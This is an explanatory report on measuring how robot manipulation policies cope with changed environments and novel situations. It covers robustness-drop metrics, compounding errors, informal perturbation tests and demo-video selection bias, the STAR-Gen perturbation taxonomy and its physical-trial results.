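# Evaluating robot robustness to changed environments and novel situations

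## What is being tested, and why a small change can make a robot fail

Robustness evaluation in robotics measures whether a robot that can do a task in familiar conditions can still do it when something changes. Most of the work concerns manipulation, in which robot arms (and lately humanoids) pick up, move, fold or assemble things. Reliable robots have traditionally worked in places laid out to suit them, such as a fenced cell on an assembly line, where almost nothing varies. Controllers that learn from data can handle messier tasks, but they can succeed nearly every time on the bench where they were trained and then fail because someone bumped the camera slightly out of position.

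Researchers call the learned controller a policy. It takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and usually a written instruction, and it outputs movements. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, write it as π(a | o, l), the probability of each possible action a given recent observations o and an instruction l. In practice, the policy outputs several actions at a time. The policy in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, uses the latest images to predict the next 16 steps of motion, each a tenth of a second long. The robot carries out the first eight before the policy takes in new images and predicts again, so the arm moves for 0.8 seconds on old information.

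### Four kinds of policy

The most common training method is behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns by imitation. People steer the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements, and a neural network then learns to output the movement the person made at each point. This can take thousands of demonstrations or as few as 50. The Toyota team call the resulting single-task policies brittle outside their training conditions.

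A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that is pretrained to relate images to text, then trained further on robot data to output actions. OpenVLA and π0.5 are well-known examples. One VLA can follow many instructions, and its pretraining covers far more objects than any robot laboratory owns. However, its robot training is still mostly imitation, so it inherits much of the brittleness of imitation learning. Some related models, which *World Action Agent* (2026) calls world action models, predict future states of the scene along with the actions.

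Reinforcement learning works without demonstrations. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a numerical reward strengthens the ones that lead to success. Its training therefore includes many of its own mistakes, unlike a cloned policy's, but usually no real-world experience. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that people's homes invariably differ from the laboratory or simulator in which such a policy learned.

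The newest approach uses a general-purpose vision-language model with no robot training. In its older form, code-as-policy, the model writes a program that then controls the robot. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models this way and found that success fell as the researchers removed ready-made building blocks for seeing and grasping. In more recent systems, the model stays in the loop, calling tools, looking at the result and revising. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control a real arm this way. It achieved at least 80% success in seven of eight task configurations, including dice flipping and block building, but successful trials took between 11 and 51 minutes on average, depending on the task, and a faster variant still needed several minutes. Success also depends heavily on the strength of the underlying model. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao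 and colleagues (2026) ran one interface with three successively stronger OpenAI models on simulated table-top tasks, and success rose from 38% to 73% to 100%.

### What counts as a change

The training distribution is the range of scenes, objects, positions and instructions that a policy's training data covers. Nominal conditions are the setting in which the policy was trained or normally runs, and they serve as the baseline for any test. A distribution shift is a difference between the test conditions and the training distribution. Sinha and colleagues describe these shifts in terms of inputs and correct outputs. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same, as when a drone's vision system has learned from daytime pictures and then flies at night. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. For example, as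 a drone's motors wear out, the same command produces a different motion. They also note that there is no agreed definition of when data is "out-of-distribution", so anyone reading a robustness claim has to check which baseline the testers used. A general-purpose model that controls a robot through tool calls has no set of robot demonstrations to compare with, so the only available baseline is the unchanged task.

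A policy is tested only by the changes that reach it, and these can be much smaller than the changes in the room. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four policies on a small real arm in normal light (about 520 lux) and dim light (about 45 lux). They succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. But the dim-light images were only 3% darker on the front camera and 19% darker on the wrist camera, so the similar success rates do not show that the policies can handle much darker images. Automatic exposure most likely made up the rest of the drop, though this is an inference from the camera settings and video, because Cowling did not repeat the test with exposure locked. The front camera's images were further in colour from the training recordings in normal light than in dim light.

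Even a slight bump to the camera can significantly degrade a policy's performance, according to *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025). A person would hardly notice the difference, but moving the camera changes the relation between where an object appears in the picture and where the arm has to go. Results in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) fit this explanation. Across six models in simulation, average success was about 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot, while changes in lighting had little effect.

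Shortcut learning makes some of these failures worse. A policy picks up a correlation that is easier to learn than the real rule of the task, and it works until the correlation breaks. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that recognises cooking items partly by the kitchen behind them and so fails on a pan lying on a sofa. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) tested this on a real arm. In training, a banana always appeared with one camera view and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon always with the other view and no tablecloth. At test time, both fruits lay on the table and the instruction named the one that had never appeared in that setup during training. A policy that has learned to associate the tablecloth with the banana will reach for the banana even when told to pick the watermelon. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because extra data helps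 only if it contains the relevant variation (*When Listening Becomes Easier*, 2026).

### Success rate and robustness drop

A trial is one attempt at a task from start to end, and the success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. On its own the number says little. The Toyota team remark that absolute rates move up or down with how hard the experimenters make the task, and they deliberately aimed for tasks with success around 50% so that differences between policies would show. A robustness test therefore needs two rates:

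robustness drop = nominal success rate − success rate under the change

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) compared simulated runs of ten policies with and without a change partway through. The change lowered success on the instruction under way at the time by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. These drops understate the effect on a longer job, because with the change still in place, even policies that had completed the affected instruction were 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one.

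Some people prefer the relative drop, which divides the loss by the nominal rate. The two can rank robots in opposite orders:

| | Nominal | Under the change | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 21% |
| Robot B | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 30% |

Robot A loses more successes per hundred attempts, but robot B loses a larger share of its original successes. A's decline looks much worse when measured by failures, because its failure rate rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while B's rises by less than a third. A is still the better robot in both conditions. It makes sense to report each robot's success rate in both conditions, so readers can compute whichever drop answers their question. The number of trials should be included too, because small samples leave wide margins of error.

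A low nominal success rate also limits how far a policy can fall, so a bad policy can look robust if the drop is reported without the baseline. One of Cowling's four policies succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials in normal light, so its success rate could not have dropped by more than 20 percentage points in any conditions.

Good scores under nominal conditions can also mislead, because they can hide differences between policies that appear when the environment changes. In the Toyota team's simulations, policies with broad pretraining were statistically better than single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks under nominal conditions, and on 10 of the same 16 after a shift in factors such as lighting, textures and camera position.

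### How small errors grow

A robot's mistake can affect its later inputs, because each action changes what the camera records next, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Suppose the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left and tips the cup. The next image contains a tilted cup, and if no demonstration included one, the policy has no example to follow and its next movement will probably be worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, identified this as the flaw in treating imitation as ordinary supervised learning, where test inputs come from the same source as the training data. *Physical AI* (2026) calls it policy-induced distribution shift, meaning that the robot's own actions take it outside its training distribution, even if nobody changes the environment.

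*How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) gives an example from a 2026 robotics competition, where some attempts to flip soft parcels stopped halfway or slipped. This left the parcel in a position that rarely appeared in the demonstrations. The policy's next action was then less reliable and could make the error worse, until the task failed.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance at every step of making an error from which it can't recover. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At ten steps a second, those 100 steps take only ten seconds. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the robot would finish 90% of its trials, and at 2% it would finish 13%. A change in lighting or camera angle that makes each step only slightly less reliable can therefore make the robot fail most of its trials.

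This is only an illustration, because real errors are neither independent nor always fatal. The classic theoretical result allows for errors that lead to more errors. If a policy errs with probability ε per step on the states an expert would visit, then over T steps it can make as many as T²ε mistakes. Roughly, the chance of a first mistake is up to Tε, and that mistake can lead to errors on up to T further steps. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the bound is 100, so every step could be wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also offers a remedy, which is to run the learned policy, have the expert supply the correct action for the states the policy reaches, and retrain on those states as well. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a single mistake within a few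 steps.

The worst case is even worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as joint angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some well-behaved, stable systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task. They constructed these systems to be hard. Demonstrations that cover more of the possible states help avoid this growth, as do policies that sample from several plausible actions or commit to a short sequence of actions at a time.

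The Toyota policy's eight steps are an example of that last practice, called action chunking. The usual justification is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong. With a 1% risk per decision instead of per step, the robot would finish a 100-step task, which takes 13 decisions, about 88% of the time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation and found that it accounts for the smaller part of chunking's benefit. In the paper's experiments, chunking mainly made up for policies' short memory when they copied demonstrators who act on what they remember. Policies with a long enough memory did best when they replanned at every step. For a tester, chunking matters most because the robot can't react to anything that happens around it while a chunk is running.

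A model that inspects the scene after each motion and retries failed grasps, as Jia and colleagues' system does, should recover from more of its errors, so the 37% figure fits it poorly. The inspections and retries add minutes to the task.

### A changed environment or a novel situation

In the cases so far, the robot should carry on with its task. In a changed environment, the task is the same but the lighting, objects or surroundings differ, such as when the cup is blue instead of white or the table is in another room. In a novel situation, an event or the context changes what the robot should do, and often it should stop. For example, a hand reaches into the workspace, or the instruction names an object that isn't there.

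There are borderline cases. If someone slides the cup ten centimetres to the left, Gao and colleagues would class this as a behavioural change, because an expert would have to move the arm differently. But the job is still to pick up the cup, so it is best to treat this as a changed environment and score the robot on whether it succeeds.

Tests of novel situations need a score other than task completion, because completing the task may be the wrong outcome and would still count as a success. Training by imitation does little to prepare a policy for such cases. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, note that demonstrations start with an instruction and end when the task is done, and that some developers also cut out the moments when the robot stands still, so the data contains no examples of staying still. They gave six policies an empty instruction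 in simulation. All six started moving in every trial, and five of them completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. Stopping partway also seems to be hard. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several policies that did not complete a prohibited task from its starting position did complete it when they took over partway through.

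## Disturbing the robot by hand: what informal tests reveal

The easiest way to test robustness is to interfere with the robot while it works. Someone nudges the object, covers a camera or gets in the arm's way, and the experimenters watch whether the robot still finishes the task. A perturbation is any deliberate change to a task's conditions made to see whether the policy still succeeds. In an informal perturbation test, the experimenters improvise the change, without a fixed list of conditions, a planned number of trials or a baseline. Roboticists have long done this. The traditional tool at Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, is a hockey stick, according to A3's *Man With Hockey Stick Can’t Stop Boston Dynamics’ Atlas*.

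The best-documented case, from 2019, is still worth a close look because the same team also ran a large systematic test on the same task.

### The glove, the blanket and the giraffe

OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary solving algorithm chose the moves, and a learned policy carried them out, either by rotating a face or by flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that varied conditions such as cube size, finger friction and gravity, over ranges that widened as the policy improved. The team then ran the policy on the physical hand and disturbed the hand and cube. They put a rubber glove on the hand, which changed its friction and surface shape. They also strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush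 giraffe.

Accounts of the outcome differ in how much success they claim. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) says that the hand could still perform "multiple face rotations and cube flips" in all these conditions, and that the experiments were not quantified. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), says "most flips and face rotations", "though not at peak performance". MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* reported that the hand had solved the cube with the glove on and with fingers tied. The team published no counts to support "most", which implies a proportion, or "solved", which implies a complete sequence of moves.

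They did count successes on the undisturbed task. The best policy attempted the same scramble ten times. In six trials it completed half the scramble, which is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 face rotations, and in two it completed all 26 rotations. These are the 60% and 20% success rates in the blog post. Both figures come from trials using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. Critics objected to the use of these sensors at the time, as *Cube Controversy* recounts. With cameras alone, the same policy completed half the scramble in two of ten trials and the full scramble in none.

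With a baseline that low, a dropped cube is little evidence that the glove hurts performance, because the bare hand also failed to finish a full scramble in eight of ten trials. A short success is also little evidence that the glove does no harm. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves per trial, which corresponds to a failure risk of roughly 3.6% per move if the risk is constant. At that rate, the hand would complete ten moves in a row 69% of the time. If the glove doubled the risk, the hand would still complete ten moves in a row 47% of the time, often enough to capture on video, but its success rate on the full 43-move sequence would fall from 21% to 4%.

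The novelty of the disturbances is also debatable. The team never trained the policy with a glove but did train it with many levels of finger friction, which is part of what a glove changes. The tied fingers and the blanket have no obvious counterpart in training. OpenAI used the tied fingers and the pushes to illustrate the policy's robustness, as Liang and Kurenkov note in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, so it matters how far each one was from the training distribution.

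### The same task, measured

The team ran the systematic test in simulation, with 10,000 trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. They applied a perturbation after the 10th flip and again after the 30th. Depending on the version of the test, they erased the policy's memory of the trial so far, abruptly changed the physics, or disabled a random joint. They recorded the time taken and the failure rate for each flip, and ran the same task without perturbations for comparison.

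Without a disturbance, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4, because the policy adapted to the particular hand and cube. After a memory reset, flips were slower for a while, but the failure rate stayed close to zero. Changing the physics also slowed the policy and caused more failures than the reset did. Breaking a joint clearly increased failures, which then declined as the policy adjusted. However, in the paper's results, performance after the break never quite caught up with that of hands whose joint had been broken from the start, and those hands never matched an intact one. OpenAI's summary of the overall pattern as a return to the previous baseline therefore doesn't fully fit the broken-joint results.

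The analysis averaged times only over trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, the hardest simulated environments would have dropped out of the average as the policy failed in them, and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to improve because the remaining environments were easier. This mistake would be easy to make with a handful of filmed attempts.

The team could tell from these runs how large an effect was, how long it lasted and how it compared with no disturbance. No such information is available for the giraffe. However, the simulated perturbations covered only memory and physics, while the blanket, used on a real hand, also tested the cameras and the network that located the cube.

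### Demonstrations today

Companies still film this kind of test, usually to support a claim that the robot is reacting to its surroundings rather than replaying a recorded motion. In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute released a video of Atlas packing and sorting parts while researchers closed the lid of a box and slid it across the floor. Toyota called these "unexpected physical challenges".

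The account by Boston Dynamics is more informative. The first versions of the policy could not cope when a lid closed or a part fell on the ground, so the engineers recorded demonstrations of the robot recovering from such events and retrained the network. This result is useful because ordinary demonstrations contain few mishaps, and it required no new algorithm. But by the time of the video, the policy had been trained to handle a closing lid, even though the event looks unexpected to viewers. The video can't show how Atlas would respond to a mishap that nobody had demonstrated.

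In November 2026, Elon Musk said that humanoid robots asked to pick up an apple would fail if someone moved the table. Figure AI, a maker of humanoids, responded to this outside challenge with a 41-second clip in which its robot picks up an apple and puts it back, a person moves the table, and the robot finds the apple again. Its chief executive called this "zero shot", meaning that the robot had not trained on that particular scene. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* (2026) compares the clip with the company's own results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. The tasks were different, so 56% is not an estimate of the robot's success rate with the apple, but it does show how far a company's typical result can be from its best footage.

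When a critic chooses the disturbance, the company can't bias the test by picking a change it already knows is easy. But it can still rehearse the critic's choice and publish only the attempt that worked.

Another clip from the same month shows a man shoving and kicking a humanoid in a showroom in Suzhou, China. The robot stays upright or quickly regains its balance. Virgilio's *Un robot umanoide resiste agli urti durante un test in Cina* (2026) points out that the video doesn't identify the model or give the technical parameters of the test. Nobody can repeat the test on another robot without knowing the force of the kick.

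### Small checks in research papers

Near the end, many papers that introduce a new training method report a few trials in which someone disturbs the robot. These trials are better evidence than demonstrations because they have a baseline and a stated number of trials, but they are small, and the choice of disturbances often looks improvised.

In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a new vision encoder, the part of a policy that converts images into a form the rest of the network can use. They tested it on a two-armed robot with 12 trials per task, using a fixed grid of starting positions. Then they added a bulb that cast shadows, dimmed the normal lighting, or placed a red book and a toy tower in the workspace.

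| Score, % | Unchanged | Extra bulb | Dimmed light | Two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | 75 | 25 | 33 | 33 |
| Dispense soap | 100 | 94 | 75 | 85 |
| Fold shorts | 69 | 35 | 21 | 40 |
| Average | 81 | 51 | 43 | 53 |

The soap and shorts scores include partial credit, so they are not pure success rates. The lamp task is pass or fail, and the extra bulb reduced successes from nine to three. This policy had the highest average in every condition but lost about 30 points or more each time, so the best encoder in a comparison can still be far from robust.

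Twelve trials are enough to reveal a large drop in performance, but too few to judge small differences reliably. With an older encoder called MVP, the soap score fell from 94% to 8% when the extra bulb was on. A third encoder's score on the lamp task doubled in dim light, from 8% to 17%, but that was a change from one success in 12 to two.

*CLAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on putting a doll in a box and closing the lid, with ten trials per model. The changes were a patterned tablecloth, different light, and either an unfamiliar doll or added distractors. The new policy closed the lid in 70% of trials, both in the original setting and under each change. The comparison model, π0.5, closed it in 60% of trials in the original setting and an average of 57% under the changes.

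The headline scores of 70% and 57% therefore suggest a bigger difference in robustness than the data support. If each condition had ten trials, which fits the round percentages, the policies closed the lid in 21 and 17 of 30 trials. Most of that gap existed before anything changed. At the earlier stage, getting the doll into the box, both policies averaged 77% under the changes, but the new one had dropped from 90% and the other from 80%. Lid closing is the fairer measure of a finished task, but there are too few results to establish that one policy resists disturbance better than the other. The last condition also combines unfamiliar targets with distractors, so a failure there could have either cause.

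Tests of the same size can use more carefully chosen perturbations. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports 200 physical trials across a normal condition and four perturbations, with ten trials for each combination of model, task and condition. In one perturbation, the experimenters moved the target a short distance and put a different object in its old place. A policy that has memorised the location will then grab the wrong object, so a failure points to a specific cause.

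### What a few trials can establish

If a robot was acting on its own, a single successful recovery proves that it can recover and refutes the claim that it can only repeat a fixed sequence of movements. But autonomy can't be assumed. According to Dir.bg, remote operators were behind some of what Tesla's Optimus robots did at a 2024 event, and Tesla did not explain this during the presentation.

Failures are often more useful, because they suggest what to measure. While watching the hand, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it seemed to drop the cube more often early in a trial. In the 10,000 simulated trials, failures were indeed concentrated in the first few flips. Sharma and colleagues saw their robot start to pour almonds before the two cups were lined up, and suspected that it confused the cups because both were red. Repeating the task with cups of different colours would test this.

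The kind of failure matters as well as the number. On unfamiliar objects, Zhang and colleagues raised success from 14 of 20 attempts to 17 by adding videos of people to the training data. Attempts to grasp the wrong object fell from four to one, while failed grasps of the right object stayed at two. The videos therefore seem to have helped the policy choose the right object but not improved its grasp.

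A few successes cannot establish a low failure rate. Suppose a robot's true failure rate is p. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could be as high as |
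|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

So a robot that fails one time in four could plausibly complete ten trials in a row. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) screened simulated household tasks before disturbing them. When the task was rinsing a sink basin, the policy succeeded in ten of ten trials, but in only 14 of 20 in a longer test. The same uncertainty applies to tasks where the policy failed all ten trials. For these, the paper gives a range of 0 to 27.8% for the true success rate, using a slightly different formula.

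The bound also assumes that all n trials tested the same thing. If a tester tries four disturbances once each, n is 1 for each disturbance, and the robot's failure rate on each could be anything up to 95%.

Even after a clean run, measuring how much the disturbance reduced performance requires a baseline from the same setup at about the same time. OpenAI's team reran an old policy on a simpler task, turning a block in the hand, and it averaged 4.0 successes in a row, down from 18.8 in the original experiment. The policy was identical, but the hardware had changed in the meantime. Anyone who had compared new disturbed trials with the old baseline would have blamed the disturbance for a drop that occurred without it.

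### Which attempts the audience sees

Even the zero-failure bound can be meaningless if someone picked out the clean run afterwards, because the calculation assumes no such selection. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of at least one clean run in 22 attempts. If the company publishes only that run, viewers can't distinguish the robot from one that works every time.

Companies often don't disclose how many attempts a robot demo took. In January 2026, Figure AI released a four-minute video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher through 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave neither error rates nor the number of attempts. An uncut video can't be spliced together from the successful parts of different attempts, and a robot is unlikely to complete 61 actions in a row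 by luck if each one is unreliable. But earlier attempts may still have failed. Doing something reliably is much harder than doing it once, and viewers see only a tiny fraction of what happens, as Hacking Academia's *Interpreting Robot Tech Demo Videos* puts it.

The choice of disturbances introduces a less obvious bias. Experimenters know their robot and tend to try disturbances it has a chance of surviving, even if they don't intend to mislead anyone. They may stop pushing before it falls, or move an object only to places the arm can reach. Publishing every attempt would not correct this bias, because the experimenters never tried the changes that would have made the robot fail.

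### Why improvised tests are still worth doing

The plainest argument for disturbing a robot by hand is that it is cheap and quick. OpenAI's researchers limited their physical comparison on the block task to seven policies with ten trials each because robot trials were expensive. Poking a cube with a toy takes a few seconds, and if the robot fails badly, the team finds out before spending a week on controlled trials.

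Improvised disturbances also happen in the middle of a task. An extra bulb or a tablecloth is normally there from the start, so it tests whether a policy can work in a different scene, while moving an object halfway through tests whether the policy detects that its information is out of date. Timing can matter too, because Atlas also moves in chunks, and a shove early in a chunk may have a different effect from one near its end.

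This advantage is shrinking because researchers now disturb robots mid-task in simulation too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has a numbered list of such disturbances, including an object that blocks the target area and a fault that makes the robot repeat old actions. Pakdamansavoji also ran a condition in which the change was already present when the instruction began, which helps separate the difficulty of a new layout from that of being interrupted. But simulated disturbances can be simpler than real ones. The joint disturbance in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* moves the arm to a new position in one step without simulating the force of a push.

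The strongest reason to keep improvising is that a fixed list contains only what its author thought of. People who spend an afternoon with a robot will try things that no benchmark includes, and some of these will happen in a kitchen or warehouse. Testers can then add the disturbances that matter to the list for the next systematic test.

### Making an improvised test useful

Four habits turn an afternoon of poking the robot into evidence, at little extra cost.

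1. Write down the prediction before each disturbance: what the experimenter will do, whether the robot should recover, and what would count as a failure. Include some disturbances that the team expects the robot to fail. If it survives those, the result is more informative than another expected success.

2. Film everything in one continuous recording, from before the first attempt until after the last. Keep the robot, the person and the object in view, along with a clock, so that viewers can see when each disturbance occurred and whether anyone helped. Someone who doesn't know which policy was running can then score the footage.

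3. Log every attempt, including those that someone cut short or that failed for an apparently unrelated reason. Record the disturbance in enough detail to repeat it, for example "moved the cup 10 cm left after the gripper closed". Note the type of failure as well: wrong object, missed grasp, dropped object, or no reaction at all.

4. For every disturbed attempt, run the same task undisturbed from the same starting position, alternating between the two so that a loose joint or a change in daylight affects both equally. With ten attempts of each kind, a result of nine successes undisturbed and two disturbed is a strong sign of a real weakness. Nine against seven is not, and twenty trials concentrated on one disturbance will settle more than two trials on each of ten.

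## Choosing which changes to test

A robot can be disturbed in endless ways, so the claim under test should determine which changes to include. "This robot clears tables" is too vague, because nobody can say whether a failure by candlelight counts against it. The tester first has to write down the robot's operating range, meaning the rooms, light levels, objects, instructions and people it should be able to work with. Only failures inside this range count against the claim, though failures outside it show how much margin the robot has. Engineers of self-driving cars call this range the operational design domain, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists research that starts its safety analysis there.

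### Writing down the operating range

Where possible, it helps to define the range of test conditions with numbers. *ROBOGATE* (2026) defines a range for pick-and-place tasks with eight parameters, including friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.2, objects that weigh 50 g to 2 kg and measure 2 to 12 cm, four object shapes, and up to five obstacles. Two people with a scale and a ruler would mostly agree on whether a given box is in range. But the parameters don't include light levels, camera positions, instructions or people, so they would not be enough for a robot in a café.

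For a hypothetical table-clearing robot, the range might look like this:

| | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Light at the table | 100 to 1,000 lux | Direct sun on the tabletop |
| Table height | 70 to 78 cm | Coffee tables, bar tables |
| Objects | Empty cups, plates and bowls up to 1 kg | Knives, anything holding liquid |
| Camera | Within 2 cm of its original position | Remounted after a repair |
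| Instructions | One English sentence in any wording | Other languages |
| People | Adults walking past | A hand in the workspace |

The limits should come from measurements at the site, such as light readings over a whole day. The right-hand column is also useful because it lists situations where the robot may need to stop or refuse.

Current safety rules require only part of this work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers industrial robots in ISO 10218. The first part, *Robotics* (2025), covers hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse but excludes severe conditions beyond the manufacturer's specifications. The second part requires the supplier of a robot cell to provide a handbook explaining the cell's intended use and limits, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The draft revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service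 robots* (2024), has clauses on environmental conditions and autonomous decisions, each with its own verification and validation, but primarily covers human safety.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). The European Parliament's summary lists safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour among the products that need a third-party assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028. None of these descriptions of the rules mentions testing whether a robot succeeds at its task across its operating range. They mainly concern whether the robot hurts someone, so a robot that stops safely whenever the light changes might comply even if it can't do its job in changing light.

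### From a base task to a perturbation

An operating range specifies the limits, but a tester can easily forget a whole type of change when filling it in. Gao and colleagues offer a checklist called ★-Gen (STAR-Gen), which derives the types of change from a policy's inputs (images and an instruction) and outputs (movements).

It starts from a base task, the unchanged task against which the tester measures everything else. A task τ has three parts:

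τ = (p(s₀), l, R)

Here p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states, such as the possible positions of the carrot and plate. The instruction is l. R is the success function, which takes the whole sequence of states and actions and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A perturbation is a function P that turns one task into another. For example, moving the carrot to the far side of the sink changes p(s₀) but not l or R.

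A perturbation is visual if it changes the distribution of the first camera image, semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if an expert who can do both the original and the perturbed task would move differently. It can have any combination of these labels but must have at least one, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 categories. Within these categories, Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 axes, each a group of similar factors. The table applies all seven categories to "put carrot on plate". The heavy carrot and the purple carrot are examples added for this report, and the others come from the paper's own tests.

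| What changes | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Lighting and image quality; look of the scene; look of the objects; camera viewpoint | The sink is red |
| Semantic | Object properties; rephrasing; relations between objects; what people use objects for; general knowledge | "put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | Hidden properties of objects; hidden properties of the scene | The carrot looks the same but is heavier |
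| Visual and behavioural | Object position; scene geometry; object size and shape; robot body; swapping the roles of two arms | The table is lower |
| Semantic and behavioural | Manner of moving; new destination; another object already in the scene; new action | "put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | A property that the instruction names | "Put the orange carrot on the plate" becomes "put the purple carrot on the plate", with a purple carrot |
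| All three | New object | A ball replaces the carrot: "put ball on plate" |

Changing a table's colour tests a different ability from changing its height. If the table turns red, the movements from the demonstrations still work, and the policy only has to ignore the new colour. If the table is five centimetres lower, those movements close the gripper in the air above the carrot, so the policy has to notice the change and move differently. A developer can therefore prepare a policy for new colours by recolouring the existing recordings, but a new height requires recordings with different movements.

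A change's label does not indicate how hard the change is. ★-Gen classifies moving the camera as purely visual because the arm's correct path through the room stays the same, yet this was one of the hardest changes.

### What the two physical studies found

Gao and colleagues applied the checklist in more than 1,600 physical trials covering 14 axes. The first study, BridgeV2-★, recreated a sink scene from Bridge V2, an open dataset of robot demonstrations. Its four base tasks were putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, flipping a pot upright, and putting a plate in the sink. The researchers tested 55 perturbations of these tasks on 13 axes, with three VLAs: OpenVLA, the smaller MiniVLA, and a third-party reimplementation of π0. They ran five trials per model and condition, for a total of 885. The tasks came in pairs that shared a starting scene, so a policy could not simply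 memorise which task went with which picture.

Adding up the published counts for the three models gives these success rates:

| Condition | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base tasks | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| Different plate colour | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| Shorter table | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Distractors or recoloured sink | 69 of 120 | 58% |
| Object moved or turned | 63 of 120 | 53% |
| Rephrased instruction | 28 of 60 | 47% |
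| New destination | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| Object described by colour | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Object of another size or shape | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Object described by location | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| New object | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| General knowledge or typo | 9 of 60 | 15% |
| Moved camera | 8 of 60 | 13% |
| New action | 3 of 30 | 10% |

New actions and moved cameras reduced success most, and five of the eight successes with a moved camera came from one model on one task. Changing only the sink's colour reduced success to 32 of 60 trials, slightly below the result for the shorter table, even though it required no new movement. Averages also hide differences between the models. Between the base tasks and the shorter table, π0's successes fell from 18 to 17 out of 20 trials, while MiniVLA's fell from 19 to 7.

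The most surprising result is that the robots succeeded in only 62 of 240 trials on the four semantic axes. All three models contain a language model trained on enormous amounts of text, and the scene and the required movement had not changed. All 15 trials that described a carrot by "the color of a basketball" failed, so being able to make that connection in text evidently does not ensure that a robot reaches for the carrot. A larger language model seemed to help, with success on the semantic axes at 35% against 18%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

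One task accounts for much of this weakness. The models put the plate in the sink in 11 of 15 trials with the original sentence, and in none of the 60 trials that used different wording for the same job. They had trained on 50 demonstrations with exactly the original sentence, which does not occur in the Bridge V2 recordings of this sink, so they may have learned it as a fixed signal. The list of conditions also gives the misspelled version as "put plait on plate", which changes the destination as well as the spelling. If the robots received that sentence, 15 of the 60 failures are not evidence about typos. Testers should publish the exact instructions so that readers can spot such problems.

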